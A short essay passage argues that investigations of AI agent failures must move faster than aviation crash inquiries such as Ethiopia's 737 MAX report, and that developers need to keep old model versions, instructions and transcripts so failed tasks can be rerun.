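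Investigators of AI agents will also need to work faster than those in Ethiopia, who published their final report on the 737 MAX crash almost four years after it happened. A developer may replace an AI model several times in one year, so an investigation at that pace would explain a system that nobody uses any more. Developers will have to keep old versions, instructions and transcripts so that someone can run the failed task again. NATS learned that its flight-plan software had once contained a useful check only because an engineer could still rebuild the 2018 version.
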